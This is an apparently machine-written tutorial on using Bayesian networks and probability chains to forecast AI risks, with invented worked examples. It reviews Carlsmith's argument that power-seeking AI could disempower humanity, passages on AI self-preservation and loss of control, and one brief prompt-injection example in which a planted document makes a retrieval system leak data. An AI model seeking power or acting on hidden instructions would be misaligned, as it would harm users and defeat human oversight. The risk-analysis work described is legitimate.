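# Graph structures for modelling how risk factors combine into AI outcomes

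## What a risk graph says and how to read one

A risk graph is a diagram of factors and the influences between them, which an analyst uses to work out the probability or size of an outcome. The factors are nodes, usually drawn as labelled circles or boxes, and the influences are arrows. Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) tend to need one. For example, whether AI contributes to a crippling cyberattack by 2030 depends on how much computing power (compute) people can get, what AI models can do, who uses them and whether the safeguards hold. Someone who can't answer the whole question may still have a defensible view of each part, and a risk graph combines those views into a probability for the outcome.

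The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who did much to develop the technique, similarly observed in *Bayesian Networks* (1985) that people judge the likelihood of a few related propositions quickly and reliably, but judge the likelihood of many propositions holding at once only with difficulty. He proposed asking people for the small judgements and calculating the large one from them. The kind of risk graph that does this is a Bayesian network, a directed acyclic graph in which each node has a probability distribution given the nodes that point to it. "Directed" means that every arrow has a direction, and "acyclic" means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting node.

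### Where the method comes from

The engineering side of the method goes back to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Its team combined event trees, which start from one failure and branch forward at each later success or failure, with fault trees, which trace an unwanted event back to the broken parts and human errors that could produce it. They estimated the chance of a core melt, which no commercial reactor of the type had yet suffered, at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The agency's historian, Thomas Wellock, recounts in its later account, also titled *The Reactor Safety Study*, that outside reviewers praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and that the approach recovered only after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The statistical side is older, and Pearl and Russell (2010), in *Bayesian Networks*, trace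 it to the geneticist Sewall Wright. Applications to AI came later. Barrett and Baum's ASI-PATH model of 2017 used fault trees to lay out routes to a catastrophe from superintelligent AI, though without numbers, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. The MTAIR project later drew a layered map of the wider argument. Probabilistic models of more immediate dangers followed in 2025 and 2026. The nonprofit SaferAI built a set for AI-assisted cyberattacks, and Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, proposed using Bayesian networks to decide when such a threat has become intolerable. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models for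 "state of the art" modelling of systemic risk without fixing a method.

### Nodes, arrows and tables

Take an invented example with three yes-or-no factors:

- C: large-scale compute is widely available by a set date.
- K: a dangerous capability exists by then.
- H: serious harm follows.

The arrows run C → K → H. C is a parent of K, so K is a child of C, and K is the parent of H. C is a root node because it has no parents.

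A root node needs a single probability, here P(C) = 0.6. Every other node needs a conditional probability table, which lists its probabilities for every combination of its parents' states. The table for K contains P(K given C) = 0.5 and P(K given no C) = 0.1. The table for H contains P(H given K) = 0.2 and P(H given no K) = 0.01. The last figure allows for harm that occurs without this capability. All five figures are invented to make the arithmetic easy.

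A node can have states other than yes and no. In their paper on thresholds, Jackson and colleagues give the example of a node for the quality of an AI-generated payload (the part of an attack that does the damage), with "expert-level" as one state. A node's states must not overlap and must cover every possibility, so that their probabilities add up to 1.

With the tables in place, the probabilities follow from the root downwards. The capability can arise with plentiful compute or without it:

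P(K) = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34

Harm can likewise follow with the capability or without it:

P(H) = 0.34 × 0.2 + 0.66 × 0.01 = 0.0746

So the graph and its five numbers together yield a probability of harm of about 7.5 percent.

The same numbers can be used to reason against the arrows, from effects to causes. If serious harm has occurred, the probability that the capability existed rises from 0.34 to (0.34 × 0.2) / 0.0746, or 0.91, and the probability that compute was widely available rises from 0.6 to 0.84. Analysts call this updating. They fix one node at its observed state and recompute the probabilities of all the others. They can enter an evaluation result or an incident report at whichever node it bears on, which is much of the appeal for people who expect their evidence to change every few months.

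### The product formula

Both calculations rest on one equation. Pearl (2011), in *Bayesian Networks*, an encyclopedia entry that he first wrote in 1997, gives it in its general form. The probability that all the nodes take a particular set of states at once, their joint probability, is the product of each node's probability given its parents:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

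The vertical bar means "given". In the compute example the formula comes to P(C) × P(K | C) × P(H | K), and it fills in the whole table of possible worlds:

| Compute widely available | Capability exists | Harm follows | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0600 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2400 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0030 |
| yes | no | no | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.2970 |
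| no | yes | yes | 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0080 |
| no | yes | no | 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.0320 |
| no | no | yes | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0036 |
| no | no | no | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.3564 |

The eight rows add up to 1, and the four rows with harm add up to 0.0746, as before. A reader can answer any other question about the three factors from this table by adding up the rows that fit the question. If something is already known, the answer is the total of the rows that fit both the question and what is known, divided by the total of all the rows that fit what is known.

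A modeller would have to supply seven of these eight numbers without a graph (the eighth follows, since they sum to 1), but only five with it. The difference is small here but grows quickly as nodes are added. In Pearl's own five-node example, the season influences both rain and the use of a sprinkler, rain and sprinkler each influence whether the pavement is wet, and wetness influences whether it is slippery. If all five variables were yes-or-no, the modeller would need 31 numbers for the full table but only 11 for the graph.

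### Why a missing arrow is the stronger claim

This saving requires the modeller to make assumptions. By the rules of probability, the joint probability of any three factors C, K and H equals P(C) × P(K | C) × P(H | K and C). The formula for the graph C → K → H drops C from the last term, leaving P(H | K). A modeller who draws no arrow from C to H therefore asserts that, given the state of K, compute makes no further difference to the probability of harm.

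Drawing an arrow commits the modeller to much less than leaving one out. According to *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* (Textor, 2015), the manual for a program that analyses causal diagrams, an arrow from X to Y means only that X might have an effect on Y, whereas omitting it means the modeller is certain that X has no direct effect on Y. A graph with an arrow between every pair of nodes places no restriction on the probabilities (*Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models*, 2022), so it cannot be wrong about independence, but it does not reduce anyone's work either. A reviewer looking for the weak points of a risk graph should therefore check the missing arrows before the ones drawn.

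Textor reads a diagram of the form smoking → tar in the lungs → lung cancer this way, and the same reading applies to compute → capability → harm. The two arrows mean that compute may affect capability and that capability may affect harm. With no arrow directly from compute to harm, the modeller assumes that compute affects harm only through capability, which makes capability a mediator. The modeller also assumes that no factor outside the diagram has a relevant direct influence on more than one factor inside it, which is easy to overlook because the diagram doesn't mark it. A government that lets data centres go up unchecked and also neglects its cyber defences would violate this assumption.

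The mediation claim is also open to doubt. Plentiful compute may help create a dangerous model, but it also lets more people run one. Suppose the probability of harm given the capability is 0.2, as before, when compute is plentiful, but only 0.05 when it is scarce. The graph then needs an arrow from C to H. The overall probability of harm falls only slightly, from 0.0746 to 0.0686, but the probability of harm when compute is scarce falls by about half, from 0.029 to 0.014. An analyst who checks only the overall probability would miss an error that matters a good deal to anyone considering limits on compute.

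### Chain, shared cause and converging structure

Two arrows can connect three nodes in only three patterns, and larger graphs are built from these. The patterns differ in which factors are independent and in how learning the state of the middle node changes that.

The compute example is a chain, C → K → H. If we don't know whether the capability exists, compute and harm are dependent: the probability of harm is 0.105 with plentiful compute and 0.029 without. If we know the capability exists, the probability of harm is 0.2 with or without plentiful compute. C and H are conditionally independent given K, which means that once we know whether the capability exists, learning about either compute or harm doesn't change the probability of the other.

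Compute becomes a shared cause if we add a second dangerous capability, L, whose probabilities depend on compute exactly as K's do. The arrows are K ← C → L. The two capabilities are dependent even though neither influences the other. Learning that K exists raises the probability of L from 0.34 to 0.45, because it is evidence that compute is plentiful. Once the forecaster knows the state of compute, learning about K no longer changes the probability of L. With plentiful compute, for example, that probability is 0.5 whether or not K exists. As in a chain, the outer two nodes are dependent only until the middle node is known.

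The converging structure behaves in the opposite way. Suppose a power company suffers an outage whenever there is an AI-assisted attack or an ordinary equipment fault, and that each has a probability of 0.1, independently of the other. The arrows run attack → outage ← fault. Before anyone knows whether there has been an outage, learning of a fault doesn't change the probability of an attack. An outage has a probability of 0.19, so once one is observed, the probability of an attack rises to 0.1 / 0.19, or about 0.53. If engineers then find a fault, the probability of an attack falls back to 0.1, because the fault already accounts for the outage. Learning of the common effect has made two independent causes dependent, which is often called "explaining away". This is the least intuitive of the three cases, and it can mislead researchers who work from a database of incidents. Such a database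 is already conditioned on the effect, so one cause may seem to make another rarer even when the two are unrelated in general.

Pearl's 1985 paper extends these cases to a rule for graphs of any size. Two factors are independent, given what is known, if every path between them is closed. A path can follow arrows in either direction. It is closed if it passes through a node whose state is known and which is either the middle of a chain or a shared cause. It is also closed if two arrows meet head to head at a node and nobody has information about that node or anything downstream of it. Reading a newspaper report of the outage therefore opens the path between attack and fault, much as observing the outage does.

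### When an arrow means a cause

The calculations so far used only probabilities, so they did not require arrows to stand for causes. The same probabilities often fit more than one set of arrows. Dawid (2014), in *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective*, calls it "potentially dangerous" to read the arrows of such a graph as direct causal dependence, since nothing in the mathematics justifies it. He cites a theorem that two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they join the same pairs of nodes, whatever the direction of the arrows, and have the same converging structures among parents with no arrow between them. A chain and a shared cause meet both conditions, so observations alone cannot tell them apart, however many there are. Observations can distinguish a converging structure from these two because its outer nodes start out independent.

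In the compute example, the first arrow can be reversed without changing any of the eight joint probabilities in the table. Capability then becomes a shared cause of compute and harm: C ← K → H. This could happen if a research breakthrough brought the capability and investors then put money into data centres. The tables become P(K) = 0.34, P(C given K) = 0.88 and P(C given no K) = 0.45, with the figures for harm unchanged.

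Suppose a government keeps large-scale compute scarce. This is an intervention, meaning that someone sets a factor from outside. In Pearl's sprinkler example, the effect of turning the sprinkler on is calculated by deleting the arrow into it from the season, fixing its state at "on" and leaving the other tables alone. The arrow is deleted because someone who sees a sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry, but not if they have just turned it on themselves. In the chain C → K → H, this method shows the policy lowering the probability of harm from 0.0746 to 0.029. In the version with capability as the shared cause, the policy cuts the arrow from K to C and the probability of harm stays at 0.0746. The same data are therefore consistent with the policy removing three fifths of the risk or none of it.

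*Causality* (2018) makes the same point with education and earnings. Two graphs represent the same probability distribution, but only one has a trail of arrows leading from education to earnings. If arrows were automatically causal, education would both affect earnings and not affect them.

A causal reading therefore needs support from outside the probabilities. *Can large language models build causal graphs?* (2023) repeats the two usual conditions from epidemiology, that each arrow must stand for a direct causal effect and that every common cause of any two factors in the graph must also appear in it. Putting dates on the nodes helps determine the direction of the arrows, because causes precede their effects. In the compute example, the breakthrough story fails if the data centres can be shown to have come first. The condition about common causes is much harder to meet, and for AI there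 is seldom an experiment to use instead. Touzet and colleagues accordingly list the graph itself among the strong assumptions of a Bayesian network and note that it is difficult to validate fully.

Dawid offers a more practical way to test an arrow. A causal reading requires that a node's table stay the same whether its parents reached their states by themselves or somebody set them, and one can ask whether this holds for each row. For example, P(K given C) = 0.5 might describe a world in which companies bought large amounts of compute because they already had promising designs to train. If a government gave the same compute to everyone, the capability might appear less often. The 0.5 would then be sound for forecasting but wrong for deciding whether to hand out the compute.

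## Choosing the outcome, the factors and the arrows

The compute example started with three factors and two arrows. Modellers have to choose these first, and their choice limits the later work because experts can only supply probabilities for the factors and arrows in the graph. Jackson and colleagues, whose paper on open problems draws on a workshop with 22 experts, advise thinking carefully about structure at the start because it is hard to change later.

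Suppose a health ministry wants to know how likely criminals are to use AI to shut down a hospital. It has a lot to decide before it asks anyone for a probability.

### The outcome

The ministry's question is too vague to forecast. Readers will disagree about whether it covers a hospital that cancels routine operations for an afternoon or only one that closes for weeks, and whether it covers an attack in which the criminals used a chatbot only to tidy up their ransom note. This version is less ambiguous: during 2028, a ransomware attack (one that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) makes at least one hospital in the country turn away ambulances for 72 hours or more, and the official investigation finds that the attackers used a language model to break in. The date matters as much as the threshold, because such an attack is much more likely over ten years than over one, and experts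 who aren't given a date will each assume their own.

Laws and company policies vary in how well they pass this test. Jackson and colleagues report that California's Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risk by reference to events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, both of which a reader can measure. Developers' safety policies have often relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, where uplift means the added risk from access to an AI system. The concern is real, but nobody could tell when the uplift became meaningful.

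Even a numerical threshold needs a named source and a rule for deciding whether AI was involved. The workshop participants noted that damage estimates for the same kinds of incident vary widely between sources, and that public trackers of software vulnerabilities typically don't record AI's part in an attack even when other sources confirm it. The ministry's version relies on the official investigation, so if investigators never look for AI, the outcome will not be counted, however many hospitals close. The ministry might do better to forecast all such closures and put the attackers' use of AI in a separate node.

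*Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025), a thesis on extracting risk graphs from written arguments, reproduces some forecasting questions that vary in how clearly they define the outcome (in the chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*). One is whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, which is clear. Another is whether there will be an "AI-caused administrative disempowerment" before 2030. This also has a date, but two forecasters could give it very different probabilities because they imagine different events.

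### Factors and their states

The ministry can find candidate factors by working backwards from the closure, which requires attackers to get into the hospital's systems and the hospital to fail to restore its files quickly. It can also work forwards from the technology, considering what models can do and who can use them. The list can be long at this stage.

Each factor then needs states defined clearly enough that two people who disagree with each other's conclusions could look at the same records afterwards and choose the same state. "Large-scale compute is widely available", from the earlier example, is too vague for that. "At least 50 companies can each rent 10,000 AI chips at once" would be clear enough, although someone would have to justify the two numbers. A factor can have more than two states if the differences matter, but going from two to three makes the table of each of its children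 50% longer.

Real graphs often have poorly defined nodes. *Appendix N* of Meyer's thesis contains a graph that two people extracted by hand from a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on near-term AI and existential risk. One node, "State-State_Relations", has the states true and false, but relations between countries can't be true or false. Another is described as "Probability that nuclear conflict escalates to end civilisation", but a node should name an event or a condition, and its probability belongs in the table. The graph's outcome is an "increase in existential risks", which nobody could observe directly, so it is hard to say what a 30 percent chance of it would mean.

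### A first draft and its faults

Suppose the ministry's analyst draws this graph:

- strong AI hacking skills → hospital closure
- high scores on hacking benchmarks → hospital closure
- emergency security funding → hospital closure
- weak security culture → hospital closure

The two AI nodes measure the same thing. Suppose the analyst gives each a probability of 0.4 and makes closure most likely when both hold. With no arrow between them and no shared cause, the graph treats them as independent, so the probability that both hold is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If the benchmark measures hacking skill well, the two nearly always occur together and the true figure is close to 0.4. The analyst could merge the two nodes. But if the ministry expects to learn about AI skills mainly from benchmark results, it is better to keep the score as a child of the skill, with no arrow from the score to the closure,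 because a high score doesn't itself help attackers get into a hospital.

The extractors in *Appendix N* faced a subtler form of this problem when they had to decide whether AI that helps a regime monitor its citizens is a cause of a stable repressive regime or part of the definition of one. If it is part of the definition, the arrow only restates that definition, and a high probability in the table is not evidence about the world.

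The arrow from emergency funding runs from effect to cause. The analyst may have noticed that hospitals with emergency funding had more closures than others, but ministries tend to give out this money after an attack. The forecast might still be accurate, because the same probabilities can fit arrows in either direction. But the policy advice would be wrong, because the draft, read as causal, implies that the ministry could prevent closures by cancelling the funding. Adding dates to the factors fixes the problem, since the graph can then show that closures in 2026 lead to funding in 2027, which makes a closure in 2028 less likely.

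"Weak security culture" is too vague for a node that experts have to give a probability. One expert might picture servers with out-of-date software and answer 0.8, while another pictures staff who open suspicious emails and answers 0.3. Their average, 0.55, doesn't estimate the probability of either event. It would be worse if both answered 0.5, because then nobody would notice that they had different events in mind. The analyst could replace the node with a measurable one, such as "in the national cyber agency's scan of December 2027, more than a quarter of hospitals have an internet-facing system with a critical flaw that became public at least 90 days earlier".

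The repaired graph has six nodes and five arrows:

- closures in 2026 → emergency funding in 2027 → unpatched systems in December 2027 → closure in 2028
- AI hacking skills → closure in 2028
- AI hacking skills → benchmark scores

### Checking the missing arrows

Six nodes make 15 pairs, and only five of those pairs have an arrow. The analyst should state the assumption behind each of the ten missing arrows. At least three of these assumptions look doubtful.

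The graph has no arrow from funding to closure, which implies that money helps only by reducing the number of unpatched systems. But hospitals also spend money on backups, and a hospital with good backups might reopen within 72 hours even if the attackers got in easily. The graph also has no arrow from AI skills to unpatched systems, although the hospital's technicians can use the same models as criminals to find flaws. It also omits the effect of past ransoms on later attacks. A gang that collected a ransom in 2026 may well come back in 2028, whatever has happened to funding in between. For each missing effect, the analyst should either add an arrow or give a reason to think the effect is small.

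The same review can reveal a missing node. If poor finances leave some hospitals with both old software and no backups, the two weaknesses will tend to occur together, so the graph needs a node for their shared cause.

### How much detail to include

An analyst who does this honestly will want to add nodes for backups, staff training, insurance and the police. It is easy to underestimate how much work each addition creates. Jackson and colleagues measure this by counting pairs of parameters, the numbers that someone must estimate. A model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairwise correlations, so five parameters have 10 and ten have 45. An eleventh parameter would add ten more, and someone must estimate each of those correlations or assume it is zero.

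Most current models assume that none of these correlations exist, which the workshop paper calls rarely justified. For example, a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection, so an expert who underestimates AI at one step of an attack will probably underestimate it at the next. But modelling the correlations explicitly adds parameters that can be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose.

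A fine-grained graph can represent dependencies that a coarse one hides. It also suits some questions better. If the ministry is choosing between spending on patching and spending on backups, each needs its own node. If it only wants to know whether the risk exceeds some limit, a smaller graph may be enough. The workshop participants broadly agreed that different questions may call for different models.

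Several participants nevertheless doubted that the available data justify much complexity. When evidence is sparse and noisy, they argued, extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy and make the result depend heavily on assumptions that nobody can support. Records of past incidents often show that an attack happened but not which tools the attackers used or what the AI contributed, so an analyst who gives each step its own node has no data for most of them. Effort spent on one detailed scenario also leaves less for others. Participants pointed out that many current methods may yield only a lower bound on risk because they cover only a fraction of the possible scenarios.

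The sceptics seem right that an analyst should start with a small graph. It is easier to check, and removing a node often doesn't change the forecast. In the earlier chain from compute through capability to harm, removing the capability node leaves three numbers to estimate instead of five: the 0.6 for compute, and probabilities of harm of 0.105 with plentiful compute and 0.029 without it. The overall probability of harm is still 0.0746. But the analyst no longer has a place to enter an evaluation of the capability, and an expert must judge the 0.105 directly, which may be harder. So a node is worth including if there will be evidence about it, if a policy could change it or if experts can't judge the larger step without it. A shared cause should usually stay too, since its children will look independent without it.

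### Searching through the aspects of a system

The steps so far assume that the analyst can think of the right factors. Published methods find them in different ways, and the most systematic comes from probabilistic risk assessment. In this engineering practice, analysts estimate how likely a failure is and how bad it would be by tracing the paths that lead to it. An engineer assessing a power grid can draw its generators, lines and transformers and combine their known failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that modern AI systems can't be broken down into parts this way and can fail in ways nobody has listed.

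They therefore begin with aspects of the system, which they divide into four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as knowledge of biochemistry
- affordances, meaning the connections and surroundings that let the system act, such as unrestricted internet access
- impact domains, meaning the people, institutions or ecosystems that could come to harm

The taxonomy has five levels, from these categories down to individual hazards. The lowest levels contain examples, and assessors must add hazards that fit the system they are assessing.

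For each aspect, the assessor holds the others fixed and considers what harm would become possible if this one reached its highest plausible level. In the paper, this is called bottleneck analysis. Assessors can then look at pairs of aspects, which is also a good way to catch missing arrows. They trace pathways forwards from an aspect and backwards from a harm. One of the paper's examples would be a chain in a risk graph. An AI system can add outside documents to its own knowledge base. An attacker plants a document containing hidden instructions, the system later retrieves it while answering a routine query, and private data goes to the wrong person.

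Wisakanto and colleagues have turned the method into a spreadsheet workbook. An early version was in initial user testing when they described it. Assessors place the severity and likelihood of each scenario in broad bands instead of giving exact figures. The workbook then produces a report card of risk levels, a matrix that counts scenarios by severity and likelihood, and a log of the reasoning. Wisakanto and colleagues favour breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". They suggest a Bayesian network for clusters of related pathways, but the workbook doesn't build one. An analyst who builds one should be careful with the bands, because when assessors disagree, the procedure favours the highest reasonable estimate so as not to understate the risk, whereas a network needs best guesses.

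### Starting from a scenario

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) uses a quicker method to model six risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber offence, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. For each, Chin identifies a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws a flowchart of one example scenario. For CBRN weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

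Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether it follows a direct path or arises from feedback and cascades. The second dimension is useful for spotting feedback loops, which an ordinary Bayesian network can't contain. Chin's labels are open to dispute. For example, Chin describes the reach of CBRN risk as internalised, meaning that the consequences fall mainly on those involved in the activity, but a CBRN weapon can be released on people who have no part in it.

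The flowcharts contain no probabilities, and Chin doesn't intend them as quantitative models. They give an analyst a concrete first draft much faster than searching a taxonomy would. But a flowchart of one scenario leaves out other routes to the same harm, so an analyst who only added probabilities to it would probably understate the harm's total probability.

### Extracting a graph from written arguments

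Many people have explained in prose how they think AI could lead to disaster, and their arguments implicitly contain graphs. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to map such arguments by hand. The team started from an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, reviewed the literature and consulted experts. In *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, Meyer puts the work at 200 to 400 expert-hours per model.

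Meyer built AMTAIR (Automating Transformative AI Risk Modeling) to automate this work with language models. In the first attempt, half the nodes were subtly wrong, several arrows pointed backwards, and repeated runs on the same text gave different graphs. Meyer then split the task into two steps. First, the language model lists the factors and what influences what, and a person can check this structure before the second step. The program then generates a question for every probability the graph needs, and the language model answers from the text, either by finding a stated figure or by translating a phrase such as "very likely" into a number.

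Where the text gives no guidance, the program assumes as little as possible, so it assigns a probability of 0.5 to a yes-or-no node with no other information. Meyer calls such estimates conservative in the chapter *AMTAIR*, but that is hard to accept for a node such as "catastrophe occurs".

The main product is a graph of the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI could be an existential risk. It has 23 nodes and 29 arrows, which leaves 224 pairs of nodes with no arrow between them. Carlsmith probably did not consider most of these pairs.

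To see how well people do at the same task, Meyer asked Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer to extract graphs independently from the Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen paper. Each of them took four to six hours. According to *Appendix M*, their graphs overlapped by about 85 percent on the main causal relationships and about 70 percent on the nodes, after allowing for different names. They agreed less about probabilities, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their estimates and some differences as large as 30 percentage points.

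The appendix reports that AMTAIR achieved F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.80 on the structure of well-organised arguments. An F1 score combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system finds, and 1 is perfect. Performance was about 20 percent worse on informal blog posts than on academic papers. The extracted probabilities were within 0.15 of expert estimates in 70 percent of cases. That margin is wide for low probabilities, since an expert's 0.05 could become 0.20 and still count as a success.

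There are reasons to treat these figures as rough impressions. In the chapter *AMTAIR*, Meyer writes that comprehensive validation "remains future work" and describes what tests "would likely reveal". The chapter gives 70 to 80 percent structural accuracy as a level at which the system might be useful, not as a result. It also reports that AMTAIR processed the Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen paper in under two minutes, whereas *Appendix N* treats such a run as hypothetical. The simplest test case, a three-node graph of rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, contains a mistake. The published output gives the sprinkler a probability of 0.448 and wet grass 0.322, but the accompanying tables imply 0.322 for the sprinkler and 0.453 for wet grass, so the two figures appear to have been swapped. Newer models would probably do better than the GPT-4 and Claude models Meyer used, but this would need to be tested.

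In *Discussion*, Meyer explains that the system tends to miss connections that an author leaves unstated. Given a sentence suggesting that commercial pressure could undermine technical safety work, it might record the pressure and the safety work as separate, unconnected claims. In a Bayesian network, omitting that connection may imply that the two are independent, which the author would have denied. Meyer recommends human review and plans to test the system on contradictory or deceptive texts, but hasn't yet run those tests. Even a perfect extraction would show only what the author of the source text believes.

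Sometimes a text supports more than one graph. *Appendix M* gives an example passage arguing that advanced AI will probably seek resources and try to preserve itself, and that without careful alignment this could be catastrophic. One reader draws a chain from advanced AI through unaligned goals to catastrophe. Another draws resource-seeking, self-preservation and failed alignment as three separate parents of catastrophe, with advanced AI as a shared cause of the first two. Both are fair readings, but only the second graph has a separate node for alignment, so an analyst can work out what better alignment would achieve only from that one. Running the extraction several times and comparing the arrows is an easy way to find such choices before anyone estimates probabilities.

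## Chains: multiplying the steps that lead to an outcome

AMTAIR's graph of Carlsmith's argument has 23 nodes, but Carlsmith got his own estimate by multiplying six numbers. Many forecasts about AI work this way. The forecaster lists the steps that must all happen before the outcome can, gives each a probability and multiplies them. This takes no software, and a reader who disagrees about one step can change its number and see how the result changes. The method also goes wrong easily, usually because the number given for a later step is not its probability given that all the earlier steps have happened.

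### What each step is conditional on

The multiplication rests on the chain rule of probability, the same rule that gave the joint probability of compute, capability and harm. For any events A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The probability that every step in a longer chain occurs is the product of each step's probability given all the earlier steps. This rule holds for any events in any order, whether or not they are independent or cause one another.

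Suppose the health ministry is worried about one particular route to a hospital closure. A developer releases a powerful model for anyone to download, a gang uses the model to break into a hospital, and the hospital then turns away ambulances for 72 hours. Without a release, the gang can still rent access to the model, but the developer may notice the attack and close the gang's account. The ministry's figures, all invented, are:

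- release: 0.5
- break-in: 0.4 after a release and 0.2 without one
- closure after a break-in: 0.5 if the developer has released the model and 0.1 if not
- closure without such a break-in: 0.02

An analyst might use any of three probabilities for the last step:

| Probability used for the last step | Value | Product of the three steps |
|---|---|---|
| P(closure) | 0.124 | 0.025 |
| P(closure given break-in) | 0.367 | 0.073 |
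| P(closure given break-in and release) | 0.5 | 0.100 |

Only the bottom row is right. P(closure) is far too low because it includes the cases in which nobody broke in. P(closure given break-in) is closer but still too low, because it includes the third of break-ins that happen without a release, which seldom close the hospital.

An analyst can condition each step on the previous one alone if, once that step has happened, the earlier steps don't change the probability of the next. In a graph, this means no arrow from release to closure and no shared cause of the two. To test this, the analyst can ask an expert to suppose that the gang has broken in and say whether the chance of closure depends on how the gang got the model. If it does, the analyst has to mention the release as well when asking about closure.

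The analyst could also redefine the middle step as "a gang breaks in with a downloaded copy". That can't happen without a release, so P(closure given break-in) is now 0.5 and the analyst can ignore the first step when estimating the third. The product is still the probability of this route alone. The total probability of a closure is higher, at 0.124, because hospitals also close after attacks with rented access and for reasons unrelated to the model.

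### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power for themselves will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. He gave each of six premises a probability, assuming that all the earlier premises are true. The last column below, calculated from his figures, gives the probability that each premise is the first false one.

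| Premise | Probability given the earlier premises | Probability that the chain stops here |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans and understands what power over people would gain it | 0.65 | 0.350 |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 0.80 | 0.130 |
| It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.312 |
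| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.073 |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 0.40 | 0.081 |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.003 |
| All six premises hold | | 0.051 |

The calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5 percent. Carlsmith gave his two lowest figures, both 40 percent, to the difficulty of building safe systems and to the step from a trillion dollars of damage to the end of human control. He expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, and he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of humans losing control.

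He was unsure of these numbers. The total ranged from about 1 percent with optimistic figures for the premises to about 40 percent with pessimistic ones, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. In May 2022 he raised the total to over 10 percent. The report doesn't give new figures for the premises, but raising both of the 40 percent figures to 57 percent would bring the total above 10 percent.

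These figures are best taken from Carlsmith's report. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* attributes a different list to him, which starts with transformative AI "this century" and has the probabilities 0.80, 0.95, 0.40, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.65. It gives their product as 5 percent, but they multiply to 6.4 percent.

### Keeping the branches where the chain stops

The last column of the table shows Carlsmith's chain as an event tree. At each premise the tree splits into a branch where the premise holds and a branch where it fails. For example, the probability that the first two premises hold and the third fails is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.312. Exactly one of the seven possible endings must occur, so their probabilities add up to 1.

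An analyst who reports only the final 5 percent omits the other endings, some of which matter. On Carlsmith's figures, there is an 8 percent chance that AI systems seeking power do over a trillion dollars of damage and people then regain control. The probability of damage on that scale is 13.5 percent if we include the endings in which people don't regain control. That would be useful to a finance ministry even if it had no view on existential risk. The tree is also easy to update. If the first premise comes true, the analyst removes its failure branch and divides the probability of each remaining ending by 0.65, which raises the final one from 5.1 to 7.9 percent.

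Carlsmith's tree counts a catastrophe only when every step in the chain occurs. But a catastrophe might still follow if a step failed. For example, somebody might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He therefore calls his estimate a lower bound. A fuller tree would also assign a probability of catastrophe to the branches where a step fails.

The forecasting questions that McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues collected in *Conditional Trees* have this form. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three exceptionally accurate general forecasters to find questions whose answers would change people's minds about AI risk. In the results reproduced in *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, experts initially put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 17 percent. They saw a 54 percent chance that a warning incident in which an AI system seeks power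 would happen by 2050. They put the chance of extinction at 23.4 percent if such an incident happens and 10.5 percent if it doesn't.

The weighted average of branches like these should equal the starting estimate, which allows a check that a bare product doesn't. Here it nearly does: 0.54 × 0.234 + 0.46 × 0.105 = 0.175. On another question, about an earlier kind of warning by 2030, the experts put the chance of a yes at 37 percent, and the chance of extinction at 31.6 percent after a yes and 14.3 percent after a no. The weighted average of those figures is 21 percent instead of 17. Averaging several people's answers can produce such a gap even if each person is consistent, but a single forecaster who found one would have to change a number.

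### A ten-step forecast to look back on

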